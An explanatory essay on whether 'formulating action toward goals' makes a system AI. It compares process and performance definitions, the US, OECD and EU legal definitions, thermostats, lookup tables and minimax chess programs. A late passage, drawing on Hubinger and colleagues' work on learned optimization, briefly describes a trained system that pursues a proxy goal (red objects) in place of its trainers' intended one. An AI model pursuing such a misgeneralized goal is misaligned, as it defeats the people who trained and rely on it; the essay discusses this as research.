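# Must an AI Plan Well to Count as AI? Formulating Action Toward Goals as a Criterion

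## What the criterion says, and four readings of "formulate"

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computer science that tries to build intelligent machines, and people now use the name for the machines as well. Researchers have never agreed on what makes a machine intelligent. In *On Defining Artificial Intelligence*, Wang mentions a 2018 survey that found hundreds of definitions, and he worries that policymakers have begun to propose rules for "AI" without being clear about what the term covers. Many of the definitions differ on whether to judge a system by how it arrives at its actions, as process definitions do, or by how well it achieves goals, as performance definitions do.

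One proposed criterion, which concerns process rather than results, is that an AI system must formulate actions aimed at its goals but need not do so well. A chess program that works out its moves and loses every game would meet this criterion. As worded, the criterion is a necessary condition, so it can show that a system is not AI but not that it is. Using it to sort systems into AI and non-AI requires treating it as sufficient too, at least among machines.

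The criterion has no standard wording and no recognised author. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence*, gathered about seventy definitions, and two of them come close to it, though neither requires the plan to be good. The psychologist J. P. Das wrote of "the ability to plan and structure one's behavior with an end in view". J. Drever, in a dictionary of psychology, held that intelligence "in its lowest terms" is present wherever an animal or a person is aware, however dimly, that its behaviour bears on an objective.

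### Goal, plan, execution, success

In this report, a goal is a state of affairs that a system's behaviour or internal processing works toward. A plan is a possible course of future action, usually a sequence of actions. To formulate an action is to produce a course of action for the sake of a goal. Formulating an action, having the goal, carrying out the action and succeeding can each occur without the others, though people conflate formulating with the other three in everyday speech.

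Behaviour can serve a goal without the animal having worked out the steps. In *Intelligent Agents*, a chapter of their widely used AI textbook, Russell and Norvig describe the dung beetle, which digs a nest, lays its eggs and fetches a ball of dung to plug the entrance. If someone removes the ball on the way, the beetle carries on and mimes the plugging without it. The behaviour normally gets the nest plugged, but on Russell and Norvig's account evolution built in the steps and the beetle did not work them out.

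A system can also carry out a plan that it had no part in making. McCarthy and Hayes (1969), in *Some Philosophical Problems from the Standpoint of Artificial Intelligence*, sketched a "Missouri program" that doesn't look for strategies itself. An experimenter gives it a proof that a strategy will achieve a goal, and the program executes the strategy if it finds the proof correct. Research systems often do the reverse and make plans without carrying them out. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Artificial Intelligence*, much work on planning stops at the plan, and the researchers only hope that their results will be used in systems that act. Molina (2026), in *What Is an Intelligent System?*, likewise lists deciding on actions and executing them as separate functions.

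Success is also a separate matter, and the best support for this comes from writers who judge intelligence by performance. In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) imagine a questioner who lays twenty $10 notes on a table and asks "Yes or No?" about each in turn. A player who says "Yes" gets the note. By the thirteenth round any sensible player says "Yes" every time, but in that round, unknown to the player, "Yes" gets him shot. Someone not intelligent enough to have noticed the pattern might say "No" and live. Legg and Hutter call that dumb luck and regard the fatal answer as the intelligent one. Russell and Norvig describe a pedestrian who crosses an empty street and is killed by a cargo door that has fallen off an airliner. They conclude that rationality maximises expected performance, while perfection maximises actual performance.

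So nobody in this dispute thinks a system must succeed every time. The disagreement is about whether its choice must be a good one, given the information it had.

### Four readings

What the criterion requires depends mostly on the word "formulate", which can mean at least four things. A United States statute uses the same verb in its definition of AI. A toy world from Russell and Norvig's chapter helps to tell the four meanings apart. It has two squares, A on the left and B on the right, either of which may be dirty, and a vacuum-cleaning robot that can suck, move left or move right. Suppose the robot starts in A and both squares are dirty.

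1. The behaviour tends toward a goal. A robot with the rule "suck if this square is dirty, otherwise move to the other one" will produce a clean floor. Nothing inside it needs to stand for a clean floor.
2. The system selects an action by reference to a represented goal. The robot stores a description of the wanted state, both squares clean, checks the present state against it, and picks an action that answers to the difference.
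3. The system composes possible courses of action and compares their predicted results. The robot puts together suck–right–suck and right–suck–left–suck, uses an internal model of the floor to predict where each would lead, and ranks them.
4. That comparison also determines what the system does. The robot sucks first because suck–right–suck came out ahead.

The last two readings are easy to confuse. A robot could run the whole comparison and then follow the simple rule from the first reading anyway. It would behave the same as a robot that acts on its comparison, because the simple rule also produces suck–right–suck. Telling them apart requires interfering with the ranking and checking whether the behaviour changes. Researchers who look for plans inside neural networks use three conditions of roughly this kind.

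Textbook accounts of agents, which are systems that act in an environment, build up in similar steps. Course notes from the University of Maryland, Baltimore County contrast reactive agents with goal-based ones, which hold a description of a desirable situation and must model what their actions would lead to ("what will happen if I do...?"). The notes then add agents that decide which of several alternatives is best. *What Is Artificial Intelligence?* (McCarthy, 2007) describes planning programs in a way that fits the third reading. They start with a goal, a description of the present situation and general knowledge of what each action brings about, and from these they work out a strategy, usually just a series of actions. McCarthy and Hayes had already gone as far as the fourth reading. They wrote that people often decide what to do by evaluating the results of the different actions open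 to them, and that an intelligent program "must use this same process".

Many planning programs return the first plan they find that reaches the goal and never look for a better one. It seems fair to count them under the third reading, because they still compare predicted results, if only to separate courses of action they predict will reach the goal from those they predict will not.

Each reading requires more of a system's internal workings than the one before, but only the loosest requires anything of its results. A robot with a hopeless model of the floor could meet the strictest reading by composing plans, comparing them and acting on the one it ranked highest, and still show no tendency toward a clean floor in its behaviour. The loosest reading implicitly requires a little quality, because an observer has no reason to attribute a goal to a system whose behaviour never gets nearer to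 it.

### How a plan goes wrong

"Need not do so well" covers several failures. A valid plan would reach the goal if the system carried it out in the situation described. A valid plan is optimal if no other valid plan has a lower total cost. If every action costs the same, suck–right–suck is optimal in the robot's world, while right–suck–left–suck is valid but takes one more action than necessary.

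The robot might have a wrong world model, that is, a wrong internal representation of what its actions lead to. If the model predicts that sucking in B cleans both squares, the robot will choose right–suck, which looks like the shortest plan that works but leaves A dirty. Or the model might be accurate but the search too short. A robot that examines only plans of one or two actions will find none that cleans the whole floor. The robot might also compose both of the valid plans and predict their results correctly, but compare them badly, for instance by taking whichever it composed last. Finally, it might choose the right plan and fail to follow it, because the wheels slip or another routine takes over after the first step.

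McCarthy and Hayes's division of intelligence into two parts covers much of this. The epistemological part is the representation of the world, and the heuristic part uses that representation to solve the problem and decide what to do. A wrong model is a fault in the epistemological part, while short search and poor comparison are faults in the heuristic part. A program whose only fault is short search can still be what Russell calls calculatively rational, which, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, means that it would behave perfectly if run infinitely fast. Chess programs have traditionally been of this type. Their algorithms could in principle find a flawless move, but the programmers cut the search short so that the game can finish.

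These faults affect the criterion differently. A false prediction is still a prediction, so the process remains intact however wrong the model is. Comparison is easier to undermine. If the robot picks among its plans without regard to what it predicted, it is hard to see how it is comparing them at all, and if it only ever finds one plan, it can compare that plan only with the goal. A robot that fails to follow its plan because of an accident with its wheels still meets the criterion. But if it systematically fails to follow its plans, the comparison no longer determines what it does, and it satisfies the third reading but not the fourth. So even a definition based purely on process seems to require that the process work to some minimal degree.

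### Definitions by performance

Russell and Norvig classify the possible aims of AI by whether systems think or act, and whether they do so like humans or rationally. Their own aim is systems that act rationally. They define an agent broadly, as anything that can be viewed as perceiving its environment through sensors and acting on it through actuators. Their definition of a rational agent is more demanding. For each possible sequence of perceptions, a rational agent selects the action "expected to maximize its performance measure", given the evidence so far and whatever knowledge its designers built in. Somebody, usually the designer, sets the performance measure, which scores the resulting states of the environment.

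The robot with the simple rule shows that this has little to do with formulating anything. Russell and Norvig stipulate that the robot earns one point for each clean square at each of 1,000 time steps, that it knows the layout but not where the dirt is, and that clean squares stay clean. They claim that the robot is rational under those conditions because no other agent has a higher expected score. Yet it represents no goal and compares no plans. If it also lost a point for each movement, the same robot, with the same inner workings, would score poorly because it keeps moving back and forth after the floor is clean.

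McCarthy defines intelligence more briefly, as "the computational part of the ability to achieve goals in the world", and says it comes in varying kinds and degrees in people, many animals and some machines. The word "computational" presumably excludes physical strength and luck, but the rest of the definition is about performance. Two earlier definitions describe a process, but their adjectives also set a standard of quality. In 1969, McCarthy and Hayes set aside a purely behavioural definition, which they found vague, and based theirs on internal structure. Their intelligent entity has a model of the world and answers questions from it, "not always correctly". This seems to leave room for bad planners, but the model must be "adequate", and the entity must be "clever enough" to answer a wide variety of questions and able to perform the tasks that its goals demand. In McCarthy's short note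 *Defining intelligence* (1983), an intelligent entity is "good at" deciding what to do, assuming it has goals.

Legg and Hutter worked out the performance idea mathematically. Their informal version is that intelligence "measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". The formal version is a single sum over every environment μ in a set E:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ)

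- π (pi) is the agent. Formally it is a policy, a rule that gives the probability of each possible action in the light of everything that the agent has done and perceived so far.
- μ (mu) is an environment, a rule that gives the probability of each next observation and reward. A reward is a number that signals how good the agent's situation is, and the pattern of rewards is what fixes the goal.
- E is the set of all environments whose probabilities a computer could calculate and whose rewards never add up to more than 1.
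- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment, a number from 0 to 1.
- K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment: the length, in bits, of the shortest program that describes it on some fixed reference computer.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight that this gives the environment. Every extra bit halves it, so an environment with a ten-bit description counts for 1/1,024 and one with a twenty-bit description for about a millionth.
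- Σ (sigma) means that one adds up the weighted rewards over all of E, and Υ (upsilon) is the total, the agent's universal intelligence.

No program can calculate K exactly, so one can only approximate Υ. More important for this question, the definition "places no limits on the internal workings of the agent", as Legg and Hutter put it. They allow π to be a human pushing buttons or an algorithm that prints the digits of a square root.

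In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, an agent at a playground slide can rest at the bottom or climb. Resting gives a reward of 1/32 in the first cycle and 1/64 in the second. Climbing gives nothing in the first cycle, and the ride down gives 1/4 in the second. An agent that considers only the next reward rests and collects 3/64, while an agent that estimates two rewards ahead climbs and collects 16/64. An agent with the fixed rule "always climb" also collects 16/64 without estimating anything, although Legg and Hutter present this as a case where the agent "must plan ahead". Over the whole of E, the agent that looks ahead will beat the fixed rule, because sticking to one rule lowers the reward in other environments. But Υ measures only that extra reward, not whether the agent looked ahead to get it.

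The ranking of Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Garry Kasparov at chess, is odder still. Deep Blue searched enormous numbers of positions, which is a clear case of composing and comparing courses of action. Yet its Υ is very low, because chess is one rather complex environment among infinitely many and Deep Blue can do nothing in the others. Legg and Hutter place it below a simple program that keeps a table of which actions were rewarded after which observations and chooses actions only for the next reward. This is defensible as a measure of generality, but it means that Υ can't be used to tell whether a system plans.

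### Is "intelligent" a word for doing well?

The performance side has a strong case, starting with ordinary usage. "Intelligent" is praise for someone who does well at things that call for thought, and people don't use it for someone who plans constantly and gets it wrong every time. On this view, an artificial intelligence that plans badly is close to a contradiction in terms. Most AI researchers in Legg and Hutter's collection write in the same spirit. R. R. Gudwin expects intelligent systems "to work, and work well", and Ray Kurzweil has them use limited resources "optimally".

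There are also practical reasons to judge a system by its behaviour. Observers can see what it does, but its inner process may be hard to establish. Poole and Mackworth write in *What is Artificial Intelligence?*, "An agent is judged solely by how it acts." They consider two agents with the same effect in the world equally good. Molina objects that calling systems intelligent because of the technical methods inside them bases the label on using a tool instead of on solving problems. McCarthy and Hayes conceded a risk in their own approach, that some entity might pass every behavioural test of intelligence while working in a quite different way.

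Usage gives mixed evidence, though. Wang points out that people usually withhold the word "intelligent" from a program that solves a problem by going through every possibility, even when it solves the problem perfectly. If so, doing well is not enough to count as intelligent. (The example is awkward for the process side too, since going through every possible plan and taking the best meets the fourth reading.) The older formulas quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Artificial Intelligence* also suggest different answers. McCarthy spoke of machines that behave in ways people would call intelligent in a human, which sounds like praise. Marvin Minsky spoke of things that "would require intelligence if done by men". Even planning a journey badly requires some intelligence of a human being, so bad planning can fit Minsky's formula.

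The history of the field supports Minsky's wording. In a 2007 account of AI research, McCarthy called the Go programs of the day "very bad players". He attributed their weakness to a gap in researchers' understanding and still treated the programs as AI. In this use, "AI" names a kind of system, much as "translation" names a kind of text, and either kind can include bad examples.

The performance definitions do not contradict this, because none of the measures of degree sets a threshold. McCarthy rejects the yes-or-no question, and Poole and Mackworth also treat intelligence as a matter of degree. In Legg and Hutter's formula, every agent has a Υ above zero, because some environments give reward whatever the agent does. Even an agent that acts at random scores above zero, though they rank it lowest among agents not actively trying to do badly. They prove that the maximum belongs to AIXI,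 a theoretical agent that no computer could run. The formula sets no cutoff, so a bad planner gets a low score but is not excluded.

A cut-off could be added, and Wang thinks that a definition ought to draw a line between intelligent and unintelligent things. But the place of the cut-off would have to come from outside the measure, and Molina doubts that success can yield a general line at all, since what counts as success varies with the task. Russell and Norvig's notion of rationality does supply a natural cut-off at the top of the scale, because a rational agent takes the action with the highest expected score. They do not use it as an entry requirement for AI, which would be absurd, since one second-best choice would disqualify a system. Russell's preferred standard, bounded optimality, is less strict. It requires the best program that a given machine can run, so a slow machine may play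 weak chess and still qualify, but the second-best program on the same machine would fail.

The criterion can therefore fail if "formulate" is read too strongly or too weakly. If the word implies "adequate", "good at" or "maximise", every bad planner is excluded and the words "need not do so well" apply to nothing. A reading that covers any behaviour tending toward some goal excludes hardly anything. Poole and Mackworth count thermostats among agents, and Russell and Norvig admit that one could view a pocket calculator as an agent that chooses to display "4", though they think the exercise pointless. Wang cites two researchers who accepted this consequence and declared all of computer science to be part of AI, and he asks why anyone would then need the new concept.

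## A statute that says "formulate": the United States legal definition of AI

The National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act, which became law in the United States on 1 January 2021, uses the verb "formulate" in its definition of AI. The act mostly organises federal research and education. The definition is in Title 15 of the U.S. Code, at section 9401(3).

The definition has two sentences. The first describes an ability: AI is a machine-based system that can "make predictions, recommendations or decisions influencing real or virtual environments" for a given set of objectives that people have defined. The second describes a process. AI systems use inputs from machines and people to do three things:

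- (A) perceive their environments, real or virtual;
- (B) turn those perceptions into models by automated analysis;
- (C) "use model inference to formulate options for information or action".

### Clause by clause

Because people define the objectives, the system does not need goals of its own. A delivery company supplies such an objective when it tells a program to shorten its drivers' routes. A system that had acquired a goal nobody gave it would presumably still count if it could also work toward goals that people set, since the definition's first sentence only describes what the system can do.

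A program that forecasts rain and never recommends anything can qualify as AI under the statute, because a prediction is enough and clause (C) allows options for information as well as for action. The forecast must influence an environment, but it could do that through the people who read it. The statute is looser here than the criterion, which concerns actions. The statute's requirement of a model is stricter, and a system that reacts directly to what it senses, as a simple thermostat does, seems not to meet it.

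Section 9401 defines eleven terms, but not "formulate", "options" or "model inference". American courts usually give an undefined word its ordinary meaning, which does not settle much here. Clause (C) does not exactly fit any of the four readings of "formulate". Behaviour that merely tends toward a goal is not enough, because the system also needs a model. But the system does not have to compare its options, as the third reading requires, or act on the best one, as the fourth does. It can just give the options to a person. An option also does not have to be a plan, since it can be a single step or a piece of advice.

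The definition sets no standard of quality. A chess program that loses every game still makes decisions, and its moves change the board as much as a grandmaster's do. A decision can be made "for" an objective without being of any use to it, since people often decide on something for the sake of an objective and turn out to be wrong. The verbs "perceive" and "abstract" do seem to imply a minimum. If a routing program took its traffic figures from a random-number generator, it would be odd to say that it perceived the traffic, even poorly. But that minimum is very low, and it applies to the model's inputs, not to the options it produces.

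The definition also does not require AI to learn. The same section defines machine learning separately, as an application of AI that gives systems the ability to "automatically learn and improve" from data or experience. A program that follows fixed, hand-written rules can therefore be AI if it meets the definition's conditions.

### Where the wording came from

Most of the wording is older than the act. In November 2018 an expert group at the intergovernmental Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) set up a subgroup to describe what an AI system is. The OECD's *Artificial Intelligence in Society* contains the resulting description, which the American text follows almost word for word, including the phrase about formulating options. Congress left out a sentence about varying levels of autonomy and a puzzling parenthesis that allowed the "automated" analysis in clause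 (B) to happen "with ML, or manually".

The OECD explained some terms that the statute does not define. A model represents all or part of the system's external environment. Model inference means getting a result from the model. The OECD allows people as well as automated tools to do this, so a person might do some of the formulating. The plural "options" means little, because a model built on fixed rules may offer only one recommendation.

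The OECD's examples show that the verb covered very different systems. A self-driving car's algorithm may simulate many possible short-term futures before it recommends stopping or going, which is close to the third reading. A credit-scoring system also "formulates" a recommendation, but the recommendation is a score used in deciding whether to grant a loan, and the system need not imagine any course of action or predict its results. A court would not have to follow these examples, but they are evidence of what the OECD's experts had in mind, and they make it hard to argue that the word originally meant planning.

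In the OECD's account, objectives and performance measures, such as accuracy, guide both the building of the model and its use, but the system doesn't have to reach any particular score. Another of the examples, AlphaGo Zero, plays the board game Go better than any professional, and it learned by playing against itself, starting from completely random moves. If its developers had stopped the training after a few minutes, the program would have played terribly, but it would still have used a model to propose moves, and the OECD's description would not exclude it.

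In 2023 the OECD's member countries revised the OECD definition. The new text, which the Congressional Research Service's *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025) presents alongside the American one, no longer requires that people define the objectives, which may be "explicit or implicit". It adds "content" to the possible outputs to cover systems that generate text and images. It also replaces the older description of what a system can make with the requirement that a system "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs". It does not include the word "formulate" or the steps of perceiving and modelling. "Infers how to" could suggest that the system works out a method for itself, which would be more demanding than producing options from a model. But this is still a requirement about process, so a system that infers badly can meet it.

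### Its present force

Congress has not followed the OECD's revision. Counsel Stack's *Definitions*, a copy of section 9401 current through Public Law 119-102, lists no amendment since the original act. President Biden's executive order on AI of October 2023 adopted the section 9401 definition. President Trump revoked that order on 20 January 2025, but Executive Order 14179, which he signed three days later, uses the same definition, citing 15 U.S.C. 9401(3).

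The definition mostly sets the scope of research programmes and instructions to federal agencies. As of June 2025, no federal law had established broad authority to regulate AI, according to the Congressional Research Service. This may be why nobody has had to decide what "formulate" means, since a company has little to gain by arguing that its product only *appears* to formulate options.

A bill now before the U.S. House of Representatives, the *American Leadership in AI Act* (2026), would add a definition of "artificial intelligence system" to section 9401 but leave paragraph (3) unchanged. The new term would cover any software or tool that operates wholly or partly by AI, except for a common commercial product with AI embedded in it, "such as a word processor or map navigation system". A navigation system puts together possible routes, predicts how long each will take and recommends the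 fastest, so it formulates courses of action in a fairly demanding sense. Under the bill, it could contain artificial intelligence without being an artificial intelligence system, because it is an ordinary product, regardless of how well it finds routes.

Representatives Ted Lieu and Jay Obernolte introduced the bill on 27 April 2026, and LegiScan's entry for the *American Leadership in AI Act* (2026) lists it as still pending in the House Science Committee. Obernolte has since worked with Representative Lori Trahan on a larger package. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that they split their draft into separate bills. Eleven of these cleared the committee in July, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September.

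### "Designed to act rationally"

An earlier American definition, in section 238(g) of the defence authorization act for fiscal year 2019, does use a word that implies quality. It includes the phrase "designed to act rationally", and for Russell and Norvig, acting rationally means choosing the action with the best expected result. Taken by itself, though, the statutory phrase concerns what the designers were trying to build. A chess program designed to find the best move would still fit the phrase if a programming error made it lose every game.

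A box that flashes random lights does not become AI just because its maker hoped it would behave rationally. Presumably the way a system is built must bear some relation to that aim, though the system could still fall far short of achieving it.

The phrase also doesn't specify how a system must arrive at its actions. Russell and Norvig count the vacuum-cleaning robot with the simple rule as rational, and its designers could have chosen the rule for that reason. The robot would then be designed to act rationally, even though it formulates nothing on any of the three stricter readings. So the phrase covers bad planners, as the criterion does, but it also covers systems that don't plan at all.

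### The chess program that the EU leaves out

The European Union's AI Act, Regulation 2024/1689, places legal duties on companies, so its definition has more practical consequences. Article 3(1), which has applied since 2 February 2025, closely follows the OECD's revised wording. It describes an AI system as one that "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" such as predictions or decisions.

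Four days later the European Commission, the EU's executive, approved a draft of its *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025), which it formally issued on 29 July. The guidelines are not binding. According to the law firm Reed Smith's *European Commission publishes guidelines on the definition of an AI system*, they exclude four kinds of system from the definition: those for improving mathematical optimisation, basic data processing, systems based on classical heuristics (rules of thumb for finding good enough solutions) and simple prediction systems.

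Orrick's *EU Commission Clarifies Definition of AI Systems* (2025) notes that the example of a classical heuristic is a chess program. The National Law Review's *Understanding the Scope of "Artificial Intelligence (AI) System" Definition* (2025) explains that the exclusion applies to programs based solely on minimax, which chooses a move by assuming that the opponent will make the most damaging reply. Suppose the program has two moves available. The opponent's replies to the first lead to positions that the program scores at +3 and −5, and the replies to the second lead to +1 and 0. The program values each move by its worst outcome, −5 and 0, so it plays the second. A real program looks many moves ahead in this way and scores the positions at the end of that search with a formula its programmers wrote.

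The program clearly formulates actions. It composes courses of action, predicts where they lead, compares them and plays the one that comes out best, so it meets even the fourth reading. Such programs can also play very well. Deep Blue, which the OECD credits with calculating 330 million positions per second, relied on broadly this kind of search. The guidelines still exclude such programs because, in Reed Smith's summary, classical heuristics rely on rule-based approaches or trial and error "rather than data-driven learning". Burges Salmon, another law firm, quotes the underlying idea that the definition should not cover systems based on "rules defined solely by natural persons".

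The Commission's reasoning is open to question, and a court could disagree with it. People wrote the rules of the search, but the program has to work out the move from the position on the board, which looks like inferring an output from an input. Reed Smith notes that the guidelines also cover some systems that work from predefined rules, facts and logical reasoning without learning from data, and it isn't obvious why a minimax program should be different. The same program probably does count under the American definition, because it formulates options from a model of the game and the definition does not require learning. The main doubt is whether recording the position on the board amounts to turning perceptions into a model.

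If the guidelines are right, a chess program that learned its scoring formula from data would normally count as an AI system, even if it played badly and always lost to a minimax program that did not count. A legal definition can therefore exclude a competent system that formulates its moves, for reasons unrelated to how well it plays.

In one passage, the guidelines do exclude systems because of how well they perform. *AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity*, a critique by the Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL), quotes the passage, which places systems whose performance "can be achieved via a basic statistical learning rule" outside the definition "due to its performance", even if they technically rely on machine learning. A program that used an elaborate learned model to forecast tomorrow's temperature, and did no better than last week's average, would seem to be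 excluded. The ICCL considers this one of several strange explanations for leaving techniques out of scope. The passage in effect sets a minimum standard of performance, which the definition itself does not contain. It deals with simple prediction, but the same test applied to planning would exclude a vacuum-cleaning robot that composed and ranked whole plans but cleaned the floor no better than the robot with the simple rule.

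## The thermostat and the lookup table: reaching goals without forming plans

A household thermostat keeps a room at about the right temperature without any obvious planning, so it is a good test of how little "formulate" could mean. In a simple thermostat, a sensor measures the air temperature, a dial fixes the set point (say 20 °C), and a switch turns the boiler on when the reading falls half a degree below the set point and off when it rises half a degree above. If somebody opens a window in January, the reading drops and the boiler runs until the room is warm again.

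### Does a thermostat have a goal?

Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow made the classic case for saying yes in *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (1943). They classified behaviour only by an object's inputs and outputs, ignoring its internal structure. They called behaviour purposeful if it "may be interpreted as directed to the attainment of a goal". A target-seeking torpedo met this definition, but a clock did not, because its movement, though orderly, tends toward no final condition. Their central idea was negative feedback, in which the gap between the present state and the goal controls what an object does. They did not discuss thermostats, but the idea fits a thermostat well.

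Purposeful behaviour of this kind can fail badly. Rosenblueth and colleagues imagined a machine that steers toward a moving light but overcorrects, overshooting by more each time, and so misses it. They compared it to a patient with a damaged cerebellum whose hand swings more and more widely while lifting a glass of water, until the water spills. Both aim at something and miss it, and the machine does so without a plan.

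They also separated behaviour that involves prediction from behaviour that does not. A cat runs toward where the mouse will be, while an amoeba follows whatever it is reacting to. A simple thermostat is like the amoeba in this respect, because it responds to the current temperature without predicting what the temperature will be later.

The phrase "may be interpreted" is the weak point, and Rosenblueth and colleagues conceded that their definition was vague. Their notion of behaviour was also very broad. Taylor (1950) observed in *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness* that it covers a motionless object with other things moving around it.

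McCarthy's *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (1979) argues that ascribing beliefs, intentions and wants to a machine is "sometimes correct if done conservatively". The philosopher John Searle found this absurd. In a passage reprinted in Futility Closet's *Hot Air* (2024), he recalls asking McCarthy what beliefs his thermostat had. McCarthy answered that it had three, that it was too hot, too cold, or just right. A summary by the blogger gigasquid in *7 John McCarthy Papers in 7 Weeks* (2012) adds that the thermostat has one goal, that the room should be OK.

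McCarthy's claim about the thermostat is more modest than Searle made it sound. McCarthy asked of each mental quality separately when it was useful to ascribe it, so someone can ascribe a goal to the thermostat, as he did, and still deny that it plans. Poole and Mackworth claim even less when they call a thermostat an agent, since they also apply the word to the wind and rain that erode a landscape.

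The case against crediting the thermostat with a goal starts with prediction. Anyone who knows about the sensor, the dial and the switch can predict everything the thermostat will do without mentioning a goal. The supposed goal is also fragile, because a candle held under the sensor keeps the boiler off while the room freezes. It would be more accurate to say that the device keeps its own sensor near 20 °C, and that the goal of heating the room belonged to the engineer who installed it.

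The thermostat meets the loosest reading of "formulate", since its behaviour tends toward a warm room. It arguably also meets the second reading, which requires selecting an action by reference to a represented goal. The device compares the current temperature with a stored set point, and turning the dial to 17 changes the temperature at which the heat comes on. Whether a dial position represents anything is debatable, but it is hard to deny that the number 20 stored in a digital thermostat does. The device does not meet the two stricter readings, because it only applies an engineer's rule that the heat comes on when the room is too cold. It never constructs alternative courses of action or predicts how the boiler will affect the room.

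So anyone who wants the criterion to exclude thermostats has to require more than a stored goal and a response to it.

### Two programs that make the same moves

A thermostat's simplicity could be the real reason for excluding it. Two programs that play noughts and crosses (tic-tac-toe) avoid this problem because they behave identically.

The first program looks up its moves in a table. Legal play in tic-tac-toe can reach only 5,478 positions, and the table lists a move for each one where it is the program's turn. The second program works out its move by minimax, like the chess programs that the European Commission's guidelines exclude. The game is short enough for it to follow every possible sequence of moves to the end.

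Suppose that both programs play X and have to move in this position, where the numbers mark the empty squares:

```
 1 | 2 | O
---+---+---
 X | 5 | O
---+---+---
 O | X | X
```

The searching program scores a win for X as +1, a draw as 0 and a loss as −1. It has three moves to consider, and O has two replies to each.

| X plays | O's replies and what follows | Worst result for X |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | O takes 2, then X wins at 5; or O takes 5 and wins | −1 |
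| 2 | O takes 1, then X wins at 5; or O takes 5 and wins | −1 |
| 5 | O takes 1, then X wins at 2; or O takes 2, then X wins at 1 | +1 |

The second program plays 5, the centre, which blocks O's diagonal and threatens two lines at once. The table program also plays 5, because its table lists that move for this position. If the table records the second program's choices, no opponent could tell the two programs apart by their moves.

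Only the searching program formulates its move in the stricter senses, as a minimax chess program does, because the table program doesn't compose or compare anything while it plays.

Suppose the programmer of the searching program mixes up two instructions, so that it scores moves as if O will choose the reply that is *best* for X. It scores all three moves at +1, takes the first on its list, square 1, and loses when O takes the centre. The faulty program still composes and compares courses of action, so it meets the criterion despite playing worse than the perfect table, which does not meet it.

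### Searching, and being the product of a search

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) defines an optimizer as a system that searches internally through a set of possibilities, such as outputs, plans or strategies, for those that score high on an objective "explicitly represented within the system". Whether a system does this depends on the algorithm it runs and cannot be determined from its behaviour alone. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Hubinger called the definition "very mechanistic" and mentioned another approach, Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, in which the test is whether describing a system as having goals helps to predict what it does.

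Hubinger and colleagues give the example of a bottle cap, which keeps water in the bottle but runs no search. Its designer searched through possible shapes for one that would hold water, so they say the cap "has been optimized" without being an optimizer. The same is true of the noughts-and-crosses table, because somebody worked out the right moves before the game began. Hubinger and colleagues add that a learned model that stores a separate answer for every input can never be an optimizer, however good its answers are.

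The bottle cap example came from a conversation between Abram Demski and Daniel Filan. In *Bottle Caps Aren't Optimisers*, Filan used it against the idea that a system optimises something if that thing would score much lower without the system. By that test, his liver optimises his bank balance, since he would earn nothing if it stopped working. Filan thought a better definition should refer to a system's internal workings, so that a programmer could check the code before running it. In a later review, he wrote that, as far as he knew, nobody had found such a definition.

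One reader's reply to Filan suggests another behavioural test, that an optimiser is whatever reaches its goal across a wide range of conditions. An ordinary bottle cap stays on only in a narrow range of circumstances, while a superintelligent cap with its own manufacturing arms would stay on whatever anybody tried. This test rules out the ordinary cap, but not the noughts-and-crosses table, which has a good answer for every position the game can produce.

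Hubinger and colleagues' definition comes close to the third reading of "formulate", in which a system composes courses of action and compares their predicted results. It doesn't match exactly, because a program could search among possible outputs without predicting their results. The definition also sets no standard of quality, so the faulty program is as much an optimizer as the correct one. An optimizer can also look incompetent because people judge it by the wrong goal. In one example from Hubinger and colleagues, a system trained in mazes where every door is red learns to seek red things instead of doors. In a maze with blue doors, it may efficiently reach a red object and fail its trainers' test.

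The requirement that the objective be explicit may be too strict. Hubinger and colleagues count humans as optimizers and write of an objective function stored in the brain, but nobody has located one. If there is none, even a person planning a holiday would not qualify as an optimizer. Hubinger and colleagues also say it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for a system to have a coherent objective, and that no general and precise definition of "optimizer" exists.

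### When a table stops being enough

Noughts and crosses is a special case, because a table or a few simple rules can play it perfectly. Hubinger and colleagues give a rough model of when training would produce a system that searches instead. Suppose that a training process has a budget P, that it has to prepare a system for N different situations, and that each situation needs its own solution. Building in an ability to search of strength x costs f(x) of the budget. Whatever is left over gets divided among the situations, so each one receives

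(P − f(x))/N + x

The search ability counts in full in every situation because the system can reuse it. Suppose P = 1,000 and a search ability of strength 20 uses 400 of it. With ten situations, ready-made answers alone give 1,000/10 = 100 for each, while adding search gives 600/10 + 20 = 80, so ready-made answers alone do better. With a hundred situations, the figures are 10 and 26, so adding search does better. Hubinger and colleagues call this a toy model with questionable assumptions, but it agrees with experience in chess and Go, where the best programs they knew of searched as they played.

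If the model is roughly right, good performance across enough different situations is evidence of an internal search, but does not make something a search. The philosopher Ned Block thought that even the best performance could only be evidence. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), he imagined programmers who write down every sensible conversation that could fit into an hour of typing. Their machine takes what a human judge has typed so far, finds a stored conversation that begins the same way, and types the next line. It would pass the Turing test, in which the judge tries to tell a machine from a person, but Block said it had "the intelligence of a toaster". He concluded that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the processing that produces it.

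Block accepted that nobody could build such a machine. If the judge could choose among 1,000 remarks at each of thirty turns, the table would need about 10⁹⁰ entries, and the observable universe contains roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms. But the machine only has to be conceivable, because Block was arguing against people who *define* intelligence by behaviour. Poole and Mackworth express this view when they write that "acting intelligently is being intelligent", and someone who holds it can insist that the machine would be intelligent.

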